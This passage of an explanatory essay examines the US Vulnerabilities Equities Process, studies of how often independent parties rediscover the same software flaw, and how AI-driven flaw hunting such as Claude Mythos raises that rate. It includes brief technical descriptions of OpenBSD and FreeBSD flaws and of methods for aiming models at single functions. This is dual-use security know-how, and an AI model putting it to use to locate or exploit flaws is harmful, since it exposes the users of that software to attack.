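Another question in the annex is whether the government or other defenders could detect rivals exploiting the flaw. Detecting this would show an agency that its NOBUS judgement had been wrong. Because the annex covers near-term conditions as well as current ones, agencies should also consider who might soon be able to find the flaw, for instance with a better AI model.

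NOBUS counts for less under the charter than it did for Hayden, who thought the NSA had no duty to try to patch a flaw that only it could exploit. The board could accept that a rival is unlikely to find the router flaw and still vote to disclose it, because an attack on hospitals would do so much harm. It could also vote to keep a flaw that others will probably find, if the intelligence is valuable enough. The annex gives no weights for the considerations, so the board has no fixed way to compare a small chance of a disaster with a large chance of a minor loss.

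It is also unclear how well anyone can answer the questions. The charter's drafters wanted officials to use repeatable methods "to the extent possible and practical", but the government has published no such method. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists. She said even Microsoft struggles to estimate the risk from many of its own flaws. It may know how many direct customers use a piece of code, but other companies also build that code into medical devices, banking machines and parts of critical infrastructure.

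Some people who want the government to keep more flaws are just as sceptical. *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (Hackett, 2016) quotes Matt Tait and Dave Aitel, former intelligence agency employees who founded security consultancies. They called the process "empty PR gamesmanship or simply poorly thought out guesswork". They argued that American operations already faced more scrutiny than those of rivals, and that the spread of strong encryption left spies and police little choice but to use flaws to hack their targets. Their objection and Moussouris's support opposite policies, but both give reason to doubt the estimates that the board has to make.

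### Choices between disclosure and retention

The U.S. Government charter also gives the board options between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret. The board can give certain organisations advice on protecting themselves without revealing the flaw. In the router's case, it might advise hospitals to block outside access to the settings page. It can warn other parts of the US government and allied governments at a classified level, which would protect embassies but not hospitals. It can limit how agencies use the flaw, for example by allowing its use only against one ministry. It can also inform the maker through "indirect means", which the charter does not define.

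The NSA described a similar practice before the charter appeared. Michael Rogers, the agency's incoming director, said at his Senate confirmation hearing in 2014 that when the NSA withheld a flaw, it would try to find other ways to reduce the risk to American systems. Healey thinks such a plan would be the best defence of the NSA's decision to keep the Cisco flaw that the Shadow Brokers exposed. The agency could have watched its intercepted communications for signs that others knew about the flaw, and told Cisco if it found any. Even so, he concludes that keeping the Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet flaws almost certainly went against what Obama intended, though it probably did not directly violate his policy.

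Partial measures have limits. Advice that leaves out the reason is easy to ignore. A hospital with a small technical staff, for example, may have more urgent things to do than change a setting that appears to work. A careful rival can also learn where to look from advice that is specific enough to be useful. Watching for rivals helps only if the NSA can detect them.

Another compromise, included in Daniel's 2014 questions, is to use a flaw briefly and then disclose it. Annex B has no such question, but the charter describes retention as temporary, and the board can end it at each yearly reassessment.

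### Flaws that never reach a vote

The charter lets agencies leave some flaws out of the review. It mentions restrictions from agreements with partners and from sensitive operations, but the details are in the classified Annex C. An agency that uses an exception keeps its own record of the flaw and reports it directly to the board's chair. The other members learn only how many flaws each agency has left out. For example, Homeland Security might learn that the NSA had excepted a dozen flaws, but not that one of them was in a router that hospitals use.

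The partner agreements include non-disclosure agreements with companies and memoranda with foreign governments. Zero Day describes flaws as exempt from review if agencies obtain them under these agreements. The charter's wording is weaker, since the agreements "could" restrict what the government does, and flaws in the excepted categories "may" stay out of the review. Without Annex C, outsiders can't tell whether the exemption is automatic or somebody has to justify it each time.

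The exception is hard to reconcile with NOBUS. According to Zero Day, a seller that wanted to sell the same flaw to other customers would insist on a non-disclosure agreement. That agreement would let an agency keep the flaw out of the review even though other buyers may already have it. The FBI bought its San Bernardino iPhone tool under such an agreement, and Healey thinks the FBI should have told Apple about the flaw the tool used.

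Another exception speeds up disclosure. If a flaw is found through security research or in response to a break-in, and the agency intends to disclose it rapidly, the board does not have to review it. This spares the software's maker a wait of several weeks and may matter more as AI finds more flaws.

It is less clear whether the process covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. The question became pressing on 2 December 2026, when the government announced that AI companies had privately told it about discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the process favors secrecy and probably does not apply to mathematical attacks. Some of the charter's wording supports his second point. The charter defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system or its components, and the questions in Annex B are written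 for products whose makers could patch them. A method like elliptic-curve cryptography has no maker, and replacing it would mean changing a great many products.

But the charter also has a rule for flaws in "any cryptographic function" that the NSA has certified or approved. Whoever finds such a flaw must report it to the NSA, which takes responsibility for it and submits it to the process. This suggests that the process covers at least some cryptographic weaknesses, though it is uncertain whether the rule applies to new mathematical attacks as well as mistakes in particular products. The rule also gives responsibility for these flaws to the agency with the most to gain from secrecy. Soghoian wants people from outside the intelligence agencies and the national security apparatus to take part in such decisions. He notes that only people with access to classified information can say whether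 the NSA already knew about the weaknesses that the AI companies found.

### What the published numbers show

The government has published a count of disclosures for only one year, fiscal year 2023. Agencies disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to makers or the public through the process that year, of which 29 were initial submissions and 10 were reconsiderations from earlier years. The count appears in the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a single page that Senator Ron Wyden released as the Biden administration was ending.

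The 10 reconsiderations are the best public evidence that the yearly reassessment has some effect. Agencies had apparently kept these flaws for a year or more before the board decided to disclose them. The appendix doesn't state how long the agencies had kept them or why the board changed its decision. The earlier NOBUS judgements had failed if the board disclosed the flaws because rivals had started to exploit them, but may have been correct all along if it did so because the agencies had found better tools or the targets had bought different equipment.

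The law requires the government to report how many disclosed flaws have since been patched. The Director of National Intelligence reported the number as unknown because the intelligence agencies do not collect this information, but the charter expects the agency that discloses a flaw to check whether the maker has dealt with it properly. The agencies may check without anyone compiling the results, or they may not always check. In either case, the government cannot show how much the 39 disclosures improved security.

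In autumn 2015, the NSA announced that it had historically disclosed 91 percent of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. The makers had fixed some of the other 9 percent before the NSA could tell them, and the agency had kept the rest for national security reasons. The figure suggests a strong inclination toward disclosure, but Healey points out that it leaves out products that Americans neither make nor use, and the NSA may keep every flaw it finds in those. A senior NSA official later told him that the share of retained flaws also excluded trivial flaws and those in software that the maker no longer updates.

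The 91 percent figure is also a poor guide to how the interagency board behaves, because the NSA was describing its own internal review, in which other departments had little say for most of the years before 2015. The percentage also counts every flaw equally. An agency that found 100 flaws could disclose 91 minor ones, keep the nine that give access to the most widely used routers and phones, and still report 91 percent.

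Healey spent months with a class of graduate students estimating how many flaws the government retained, using interviews, public documents and budget information. In 2016, he concluded that the government was probably keeping fewer than ten new zero-days a year and had dozens in total. He thought the NSA had probably kept dozens a year before the 2014 reform. He described his confidence in these estimates as moderate. Hackett reports that when Healey presented the work at Defcon, a hacker conference, most of the audience expected the NSA to have hundreds. Healey had assumed the same before he started.

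His two numbers are consistent if retained flaws stay useful for several years. An agency that keeps five flaws a year, each useful for five years, will have about 25 at any time. The fifteen exploits in the Shadow Brokers' first release did not change his estimate because they dated from 2013, before the White House took over the process. But the estimate is now ten years old, predates AI models that can search for flaws on a large scale, and depends partly on what officials chose to tell him.

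Nobody can calculate the disclosure rate from the 39 disclosures alone. If agencies kept four flaws in the same year, they disclosed 91 percent of the total. If they kept 400, they disclosed 9 percent. Publishing the number of retained flaws would settle the rate, but the public would also need to know how many flaws the exceptions removed from the review, how serious the retained ones were, and how many remained from earlier years. The number of disclosures can also rise because agencies are finding more flaws, even if they are keeping a larger share of them.

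Congress gets somewhat more information. According to Zero Day, the intelligence committees receive a classified annual report on how many flaws agencies submitted for review, left out of it and disclosed. Wyden's office told the newsletter that this was not enough for proper oversight. An aide said the public does not know how many decisions are unanimous, how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones, or how many decisions follow an appeal. The government was also supposed to publish an unclassified appendix for every year since 2018. It had released only the 2023 appendix when Zero Day published its article, and no later one appears to be public.

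### Whether the 2017 charter is still in force

The process still seems to be running. In September 2026, Healey and Daniel called for changes to how the United States decides which flaws to keep, which would make little sense if the government had abandoned the process. But this does not establish that agencies still follow the 2017 text, and no public document seems to confirm or repeal it.

A president could easily change the charter, because only the reporting requirement is set by law. The president can rewrite the rest of the process, including the preference for disclosure, as long as the administration notifies the intelligence committees. Healey told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so agencies would keep a flaw unless they had a reason to disclose it. The administration had promised to expand government hacking, which would increase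 the demand for zero-days.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the administration's main public order on AI and software flaws, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, working with the NSA and other agencies, 30 days to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, confirm the ones it finds and help distribute patches. The order does not mention the VEP or specify whether flaws found by the clearinghouse must go to the Equities Review Board.

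## How often a second party finds the same flaw

When an agency wants to keep a flaw, the Equities Review Board has to estimate how likely a rival is to find it too. Researchers call an independent second discovery of a flaw "rediscovery" or a "bug collision". The main attempts to measure its rate date from 2004 to 2017, when people still did most of the searching, so they give a baseline for judging what AI changes.

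### The first estimates

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, argued in 2004 that rediscovery might be so rare that reporting flaws does more harm than good. He imagined a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw. If she reports it, attackers learn about the flaw and break into machines during the patch gap. Call the cost of those break-ins C_pub. If she keeps quiet, there are no break-ins unless an attacker finds the flaw independently. That attacker would first use it in secret, at a cost of C_priv, and the public round of attacks would follow once somebody noticed. If p is the chance of rediscovery, reporting the flaw reduces the expected damage only when

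p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the secret attacks would do as much damage as the public ones, p has to be above 50 percent to justify reporting. If they would do a quarter as much, p has to be above 80 percent.

To estimate p, Rescorla assumed that every remaining flaw is equally likely to be the next one found. If the supply of flaws is limited, discoveries should then slow down as a program ages, because fewer flaws remain. He looked for a slowdown in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, and found no clear sign of one. He also fitted a curve to the ages of 1,391 flaws from many programs. Even with assumptions that exaggerated the slowdown, he estimated that searchers took about two and a half years to find half of the flaws. He could not rule out that the supply was practically endless, in which case two people would almost never find the same flaw.

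The assumption of random order is the weak point in this argument. Rescorla admitted that a zero chance of rediscovery was "clearly unrealistic". He thought it more likely that some flaws are obvious enough for several people to find, but that a large number are not. A reader objected on a mailing list that, in his experience, the bugs he found were the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla replied that the extent of rediscovery was "an open question".

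A year later Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, looked for actual cases. From 2002 to 2004, Microsoft's security bulletins credited the people who reported 182 flaws. Ozment read the finders' reports and wrote to them to learn who had worked independently. For 14 of the flaws, or 7.7 percent, two or three parties had reported the same flaw independently. Microsoft received two reports of one such flaw nine days apart, the first on 14 March 2003.

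The 7.7 percent counts only second reports that arrived between the first report and the patch, usually a period of less than three months, so it is not an annual rate. If that period had always been exactly three months and the chance of a second report had stayed constant, 7.7 percent would correspond to about 27 percent a year. The annual figure is too rough to use as an estimate, since Microsoft took more than a year over some patches, but it shows how much the result depends on the length of time counted. Ozment thought his count was probably too low, because Microsoft may not have credited every repeat report. Other errors could have made it too high, for example if Microsoft treated two similar flaws as one.

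Ozment also explained why searchers look in the same places. They use similar tools, and the part of a product that matters for security may be small. When somebody finds a new type of mistake or target, others look for more of the same. Between August and October 2004, for instance, researchers published 22 flaws in the image-processing software of various operating systems. This makes discovery less random than Rescorla assumed. The login page of the invented router is one of the first places anyone would look.

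### A private collection of zero-days

The people in Ozment's sample wanted Microsoft to fix the flaws they had found, but an agency that keeps flaws needs to know about flaws whose finders keep quiet. According to Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, there was little hard evidence on rediscovery of any kind until 2017. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits for the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation. The exploits covered the years 2002 to 2016 and came from a private group, which they call BUSBY to hide its identity. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so its collection is probably the best public substitute for an agency's own.

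Three analysts searched vulnerability databases, mailing lists and the rest of the web for signs that anyone else had found each flaw, each spending 30 to 45 minutes per flaw. They measured an exploit's life from the day BUSBY found the flaw to the day an outsider made it public. For the 127 exploits with suitable records, the average life was 6.9 years, with an error range of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted 1.5 years or less, and another quarter more than 9.5 years. Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so the average depends on a fitted curve that assumes a constant risk of discovery.

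Ablon and Bogart also compared flaws by type of mistake, operating system, type of exploit, and whether the product's source code was public or secret. None of these made a statistically significant difference to how long a flaw lasted. The class that includes the router's missing length check had an average life of 6.8 years, almost the same as the whole sample. A larger sample might have revealed a pattern, but without a known pattern, an agency has little basis for claiming that a particular flaw is safer to keep than most.

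Flaws that BUSBY bought from outsiders seem to have stayed secret for less time. Seven of the nine it bought became public, after an average of less than a year and a half. The sample is small, but the result fits the Council on Foreign Relations' warning that purchased exploits may be exposed sooner.

The study is best known for finding that outsiders discover and publish about 5.7 percent of a collection within a year. Ablon and Bogart went through the collection one year at a time, removed the flaws that were already public, and calculated what share of the rest became public that year. The 5.7 percent is the median of those yearly shares. The same method gave 0.9 percent for 90-day periods. Over the full 14 years, 40 percent of the collection became public, or about 36 percent without the eight flaws that BUSBY published itself.

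The average life of 6.9 years and the 5.7 percent describe different risks. If the risk is constant, an average life of 6.9 years means a flaw has a 13.5 percent chance of becoming public each year, more than twice 5.7 percent. One reason for the gap is that the 5.7 percent is a share of all the flaws BUSBY held, including those in products their makers had abandoned, those that had disappeared from current versions when programmers rewrote the code, and those whose status nobody had determined. Another reason is that new flaws seem to be at greater risk than old ones. Of the 127 flaws, 26 became public in their first year, and an established collection consists largely of flaws that have survived that year.

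### Public records of duplicate finds

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records instead. For *Taking Stock* (2017), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, they collected about 4,300 disclosed flaws in widely used software, such as the Chrome browser and the Android phone system, and counted how many had been found independently by more than one party. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, reported that they put the rate at 15 to 20 percent a year, with almost 20 percent in 2016. These figures come from the July 2017 version, which they revised that October, so the range is best treated as approximate. Herr told CyberScoop that they focused on severe flaws because the records were better and because intelligence agencies would be looking for flaws of that kind.

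Part of the difference between 5.7 percent and 15 to 20 percent arises because the first figure describes a whole collection of flaws and the second describes individual flaws. RAND's figure for an individual flaw is 13.5 percent a year, or about 20 percent in the first year alone, which is close to the other study's estimate.

The studies should not agree exactly, because they sampled different flaws. Public records include only flaws that somebody has found and reported, so they leave out any that only one secretive team can find. Ablon and Bogart also suggest that private teams and public bug hunters search in different ways. Bug hunters often use fuzzing, in which a program feeds the software huge numbers of malformed inputs and watches for crashes, while private teams read more of the code by hand. Two bug hunters competing for the same reward are more likely to find the same flaw than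 a bug hunter and a team like BUSBY.

The products also differed. BUSBY had exploits for products from 64 makers, usually only one or two per maker. The Belfer Center's sample came from a few products that many people search for flaws. More searchers should mean more collisions, but thorough testing removes the easy flaws that several people would find. Ablon and Bogart cite a 2015 model by Katie Moussouris and a colleague that estimated an overlap of 9 percent in software without security testing and 0.08 percent in more secure software. A single rate for all software is therefore a poor guide to any one product.

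The two studies also counted rediscovery differently. Public records show a duplicate when somebody recognises that a second report describes the same flaw. Two reports of one flaw may look like separate flaws if their wording differs, and two finders who seem independent may have talked to each other. The RAND study counted a second discovery only if it became public, so it would have missed any by a maker that quietly fixed the flaw or a spy who quietly used it. The security company Flashpoint objected that the RAND researchers knew when the second finder reported each flaw but probably not when that person discovered it. If so, BUSBY's flaws stopped being exclusive some time before the study counted them as lost.

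### From an annual rate to an exclusive period

An agency that keeps a flaw wants to know how long it will be the only one to have it. If the risk of rediscovery stays constant, the chance that the flaw is still exclusive after t years is

exp(−λt)

Here λ is the rate of rediscovery per year, and exp(−λt) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −λt. Rescorla's calculations use the same formula. If the annual chance of rediscovery is p, then λ = −ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. An annual chance of 5.7 percent gives a λ of 0.0587, so the chance that no second party has found the flaw after five years is exp(−0.0587 × 5), or about 75 percent. An annual chance of 20 percent gives a λ of 0.223, and the chance after five years falls to 33 percent.

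| Annual chance of rediscovery | Still exclusive after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart, whole collection) | 94% | 84% | 75% | 56% | 11.8 years |
| 13.5% (Ablon and Bogart, individual flaw) | 87% | 65% | 48% | 23% | 4.8 years |
| 15% (Belfer Center, low end) | 85% | 61% | 44% | 20% | 4.3 years |
| 20% (Belfer Center, high end) | 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 3.1 years |

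If the NSA kept the router flaw secret for five years, the chance that no one else had found it would be three in four at the lowest rate and one in three at the highest. For a newly found flaw, the second row is a better guide than the first, because the first row's 5.7 percent covers a mixture of old and new flaws.

The formula's constant risk is only an approximation. After one year, 79 percent of BUSBY's flaws were still secret, compared with the 87 percent the formula predicts. After five years the figures nearly match, at 50 and 48 percent. The formula therefore understates the risk to a new flaw. In the US process, the board first reassesses a retained flaw after a year, when the most dangerous period may already be over. The ten-year figures are also less certain than the one-year figures, because few of BUSBY's flaws had records that long and the Belfer Center's rates cover only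 one year. If searching speeds up, as it has with AI, λ rises and the time a flaw has stayed secret becomes a poor guide to how much longer it will.

### One flaw and a stock of fifty

Agencies keep more than one flaw. Healey estimated that the US government had dozens. If it has 50, and each has a 5.7 percent chance of being rediscovered within a year, the chance that none is rediscovered is 0.943 to the 50th power, or about 5 percent. There is therefore about a 95 percent chance that someone rediscovers at least one within the year, and on average about three would be rediscovered. Even with only ten flaws, the chance of at least one rediscovery would be 44 percent. If the chance for each flaw were 15 percent a year, at least one of the 50 would almost certainly be rediscovered, and the average would be seven or eight.

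A board that considers flaws individually could conclude correctly that each of the 50 is unlikely to be found by anyone else this year, yet somebody else will almost certainly find at least one. The board would not know which one. If that flaw is in a little-used program, the harm may be almost nothing, but if it is in the hospitals' router, the harm could outweigh the value of the other 49 flaws. The average rate of rediscovery does not reflect that difference.

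The calculation also assumes that flaws are discovered independently, but in practice discoveries cluster. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when somebody publishes a flaw, others search the same part of the code for more. After one attack that used flaws in font software, so many people looked for similar ones that they practically eliminated the class. Of BUSBY's 24 exploits that relied on flaws very close to published ones, 13 had become public by the end of the study. Clustering makes an agency more likely to get through a year without losing any flaws, so the true chance of losing at least one is somewhat below 95 percent. But it also makes the agency more likely to lose several at once, perhaps including the spare exploits it was keeping for the same target.

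### Discovery by a hostile state

All these rates describe discoveries that somebody eventually reported or published, but the NOBUS doctrine is about rivals, who have every reason to keep their discoveries secret. Ablon and Bogart wanted to compare BUSBY's collection with an adversary's but could not get the data. They used public discoveries instead and called this "a weak assumption".

The overlap between two hostile states could be larger than the overlap between BUSBY and the public, because government teams look for similar flaws in similar ways. It could also be smaller, because a team with a few working exploits for a product has little reason to look for more. One private team told Ablon and Bogart that others found its flaws less than once a year. But that team could count only the cases it knew about, and a foreign intelligence service would not have told the team that it had found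 the same flaw.

Secret discoveries come on top of public ones. If λ_public is the rate at which people find and publish an agency's flaws and λ_secret is the rate at which rivals find them and say nothing, the chance that a flaw is still exclusive after t years is

exp(−(λ_public + λ_secret) × t)

The studies estimate only λ_public. If it corresponds to 5.7 percent a year and λ_secret is the same, the chance that a flaw is still exclusive after five years is 56 percent, not the 75 percent that λ_public alone would imply. The agency would see no difference in the public record. A rival that finds a flaw may also be able to exploit it quickly. BUSBY's developers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit.

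The two kinds of discovery also have opposite effects on the public. If a bug hunter finds the router flaw and reports it, the NSA loses its exploit but the hospitals get a patch. If a hostile state finds it, the NSA keeps its exploit and may not notice anything, while the hospitals are open to attack. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, treats the value of reporting a flaw as depending partly on the chance that attackers would exploit it before another well-meaning finder reported it. The danger of keeping a flaw therefore depends on who rediscovers it as well as how often. Keeping it mostly delays a patch that would have come anyway if bug hunters account for nearly all rediscoveries, but if hostile states account for many of them, the agency is leaving its own country exposed to an attack it could have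 prevented.

Rescorla avoided the question by assuming the worst case, that every second finder is an attacker. If the board assumed the same, it would have to disclose nearly every flaw, but it has no measured rate to use instead. None of these rates includes flaws that a rival steals or buys.

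## How AI search changes the chance of a second discovery

Curl, a program for transferring data, is built into billions of phones, cars and servers. In August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team sent curl's developers their first report of a real flaw apparently found by AI. Stenberg, who leads curl's development, writes in *ignore the slop* that AI played some part in all of the hundreds of reports the project received over a few months in 2026. The 2017 rates of rediscovery describe searches by skilled people, so an agency that relies on those rates today may badly misjudge how long it will be the only one that knows about a flaw.

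### What AI models have found since 2025

The most detailed public results come from Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many were ten or twenty years old.

The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When a computer receives data over the internet, it reports to the sender which stretches have arrived, and a sender running OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD's code checked where each reported stretch ended but not where it began. This was normally harmless, but the numbers that mark positions in the data return to zero after about four billion, so a starting point about two billion away from the real data could pass two contradictory checks at once. OpenBSD then deleted the only gap on its list,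 tried to attach a new one to it, and crashed. Anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it repeatedly. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand, and nobody could have known beforehand which would succeed.

A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system, was much simpler. Like the hypothetical router, FreeBSD copied data from the network into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that it would fit. Mythos found the flaw and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of the machine.

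The ability to write exploits arrived suddenly. Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times on the same test. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic didn't train Mythos specifically to write exploits, and that the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. If so, a rival developer that builds a better general model will probably get the same skill, even without trying to.

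Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software before others had similar models. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and these partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in about the first month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, including 400 of high or critical severity.

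Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Mythos found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By late May, reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real and that 1,094 (62.4 percent) were high or critical. At that rate, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. One flaw the scan found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, and would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website.

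Some specialists doubt that Mythos was as exceptional as these numbers suggest. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier disputes that it finds flaws better than other models and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details. His view is more worrying than Anthropic's for an agency that keeps flaws, because it would mean that many more searchers can already find flaws as well as Mythos can.

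Other systems have produced good results with less powerful models. AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and repairing flaws, has been searching since mid-2025. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* counts more than 180 AISLE findings in over 30 projects that outsiders have validated. They include all 12 flaws announced in a single release of OpenSSL, the software that had the Heartbleed flaw. In September 2025, a researcher using the tool ZeroPath reported more than 200 possible problems to curl's developers, which led to about 50 repairs. The developers had been running conventional checking tools on the same code for years.

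### Why a rival becomes more likely to find the same flaw

AI lets more people search for software flaws. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos to look for a flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. Suppose each searcher has a 2 percent chance of finding a particular flaw in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 18 percent with ten searchers and 87 percent with a hundred.

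AI search is cheap enough that a group looking for flaws can try many times. If a model has a 1 percent chance of finding a flaw in one run, it has a 95 percent chance of finding it at least once in 300 independent runs. A human expert who misses the flaw is unlikely to read the same code 300 times. Real runs are not fully independent, because a model may miss the same flaw every time.

Similar models also tend to look in the same places. Carlini and colleagues assigned each copy of Mythos a different file partly because the copies might otherwise have found the same bug hundreds of times. If two governments each ask a model to rank a router's files by risk, both will probably start with the login page. They may even be using the same open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

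The fourth effect is that defenders use the same tools to remove flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148. If an intelligence agency was keeping any of those 271 secret, it could no longer use them against browsers that had installed the update.

Repairs also change which flaws are left. Before Mythos scanned curl in May 2026, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes there in less than a year. Mythos reported five flaws as confirmed, but curl's developers accepted only one, which was of low severity. Stenberg explains that the earlier tools had more and easier bugs to find. A flaw that survives this much searching is more likely to be known only to its finder than one in software that nobody has scanned.

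For most software, this removal of flaws has barely begun. The security company VulnCheck calculated that five months into Glasswing, only 9.8 percent of the findings had reached the software's maintainers. Until that share rises, AI will increase the number of searchers faster than it reduces the number of flaws left to find.

### Estimating the overlap between two searches

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many of a later catch carry marks. The same method works for flaws. Suppose an agency finds 200 flaws in a product and a rival finds 100, and 10 are on both lists. If the rival's 100 are a random sample, the rival should have found the same share of the agency's list as of all the flaws in the product. Call the agency's count n1, the rival's count n2, the number they share m, and the total N. Then

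m / n1 = n2 / N

and therefore

N = n1 × n2 / m = 200 × 100 / 10 = 2,000

The rival holds 10 of the agency's 200 flaws, so the chance that it holds any particular one is 5 percent. If a better model lets the rival find 1,000 flaws, ten times as many as before, it will hold half of the 2,000. The chance then rises to 50 percent, even though the agency's own flaws have not changed.

The calculation fails if some flaws are easier to find than others, because both sides will tend to find the easy ones. In the following example, the product has 10,000 flaws, of which 100 are easy to find.

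| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the product | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Agency finds | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Rival finds at first | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| On both lists at first | 10 | about 1 | about 11 |
| Rival finds with a better model | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| On both lists after that | 50 | about 14 | about 64 |

From the 11 shared flaws, the formula gives a total of about 1,800, less than a fifth of the real number. It also predicts that a rival with 1,000 flaws will hold 55 percent of the agency's list, when the true share is 32 percent. That share is an average over easy and hard flaws. With the better model, the rival has every easy flaw the agency was keeping but only 9 percent of the hard ones. An agency deciding whether a flaw is safe to keep therefore needs to know how hard that flaw is to find, which it can't learn from the total.

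The formula can also overestimate the total. If the agency reads code while the rival relies on fuzzing, they may find fewer of the same flaws than they would by chance. Patches and new code also change the total between searches. No agency can do this calculation for a real adversary, because it doesn't know how many flaws the adversary has found or how many of them match its own.

### Duplicate reports

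Maintainers of public software can see some of the overlap, since people who find the same flaw often report it to the same place. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the kernel at the core of the Linux operating system. Tarreau said the kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week two years earlier to five to ten a day in 2026, most of them correct. The list was also receiving duplicate reports every day, which he said had never happened before, from people who had found the same bug with slightly different tools.

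If at least one in every five to ten reports was a duplicate, the duplicate rate was at least 10 to 20 percent. That looks similar to the annual rates in the 2017 studies, but many of these duplicates arrived within days or weeks of each other, so a full-year count would be higher unless patches removed the flaws first.

By May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds was complaining of "enormous duplication" from different people using the same tools, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. The kernel's developers changed their rules, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Torvalds argued that AI-detected bugs are almost by definition not secret, Tom's Hardware reported.

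Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quotes a colleague who was tempted to assume, contrary to NOBUS, that others could trivially find any flaw reported from AI research, and to stop handling such flaws in secret. Coopersmith adds that maintainers of several programs that translate internet names into addresses seem to agree.

Stenberg has seen the same thing at curl, where duplicate reports now match in more detail than he thinks human writers could manage. In his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he attributes this to more than one person running the same tools.

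Neither he nor Torvalds gives a rate, and both maintain programs that attract unusually many searchers. The duplicate reports they receive come mostly from people using widely available tools, and an agency with a better model or an unusual method could find flaws that these people miss. The maintainers also had another reason to change their rules, since handling the same secret report several times wastes their time. Even so, this is the best direct evidence that AI leads different people to find the same flaws, and it comes from people who handled reports for years before AI.

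### Could other models have found Mythos's flaws?

Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, other companies used ordinary models to look for Mythos's best-known discoveries. The results depended heavily on how much help the models got.

In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), a company that sells code-scanning software tested three leading commercial models and two that it classed as open-source. Each model searched for the OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws eight times. With the whole file in front of them, none fully identified either flaw. They did better when Semgrep gave them only the function that contained the mistake. (A function is a section of code that does one job, and a file may contain dozens.)

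Fort also gave eight small, cheap models a single function, with an explanation of what it did and which data came from the network. All eight detected the FreeBSD flaw, but only one identified the full OpenBSD flaw. One of the models that detected the FreeBSD flaw cost 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate.

| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
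|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Whole file | Right function named first in 2 of 40 runs | Right function named first in 1 of 40 runs |
| Semgrep | One function | All three commercial models identified the mistake | All parts described in 4 of 40 runs |
| Fort | One function and an explanation | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models |

An agency's rival wouldn't be told which function to examine, and finding the right one in an entire operating system is most of the search. The rival could automate that step by asking a model about every function in turn, but this would produce many false alarms. When Fort gave six models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, five of them still reported a flaw at least once in three tries. The checking tool that Anthropic used for memory errors would filter out many of these false alarms.

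AISLE later built a simple scanner of this kind. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that it repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw with very small models. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but a second run made this less clear. In August 2026, a researcher writing for APNIC (2026), the organisation that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, described a workflow that had replicated Mythos-type findings with ordinary commercial models.

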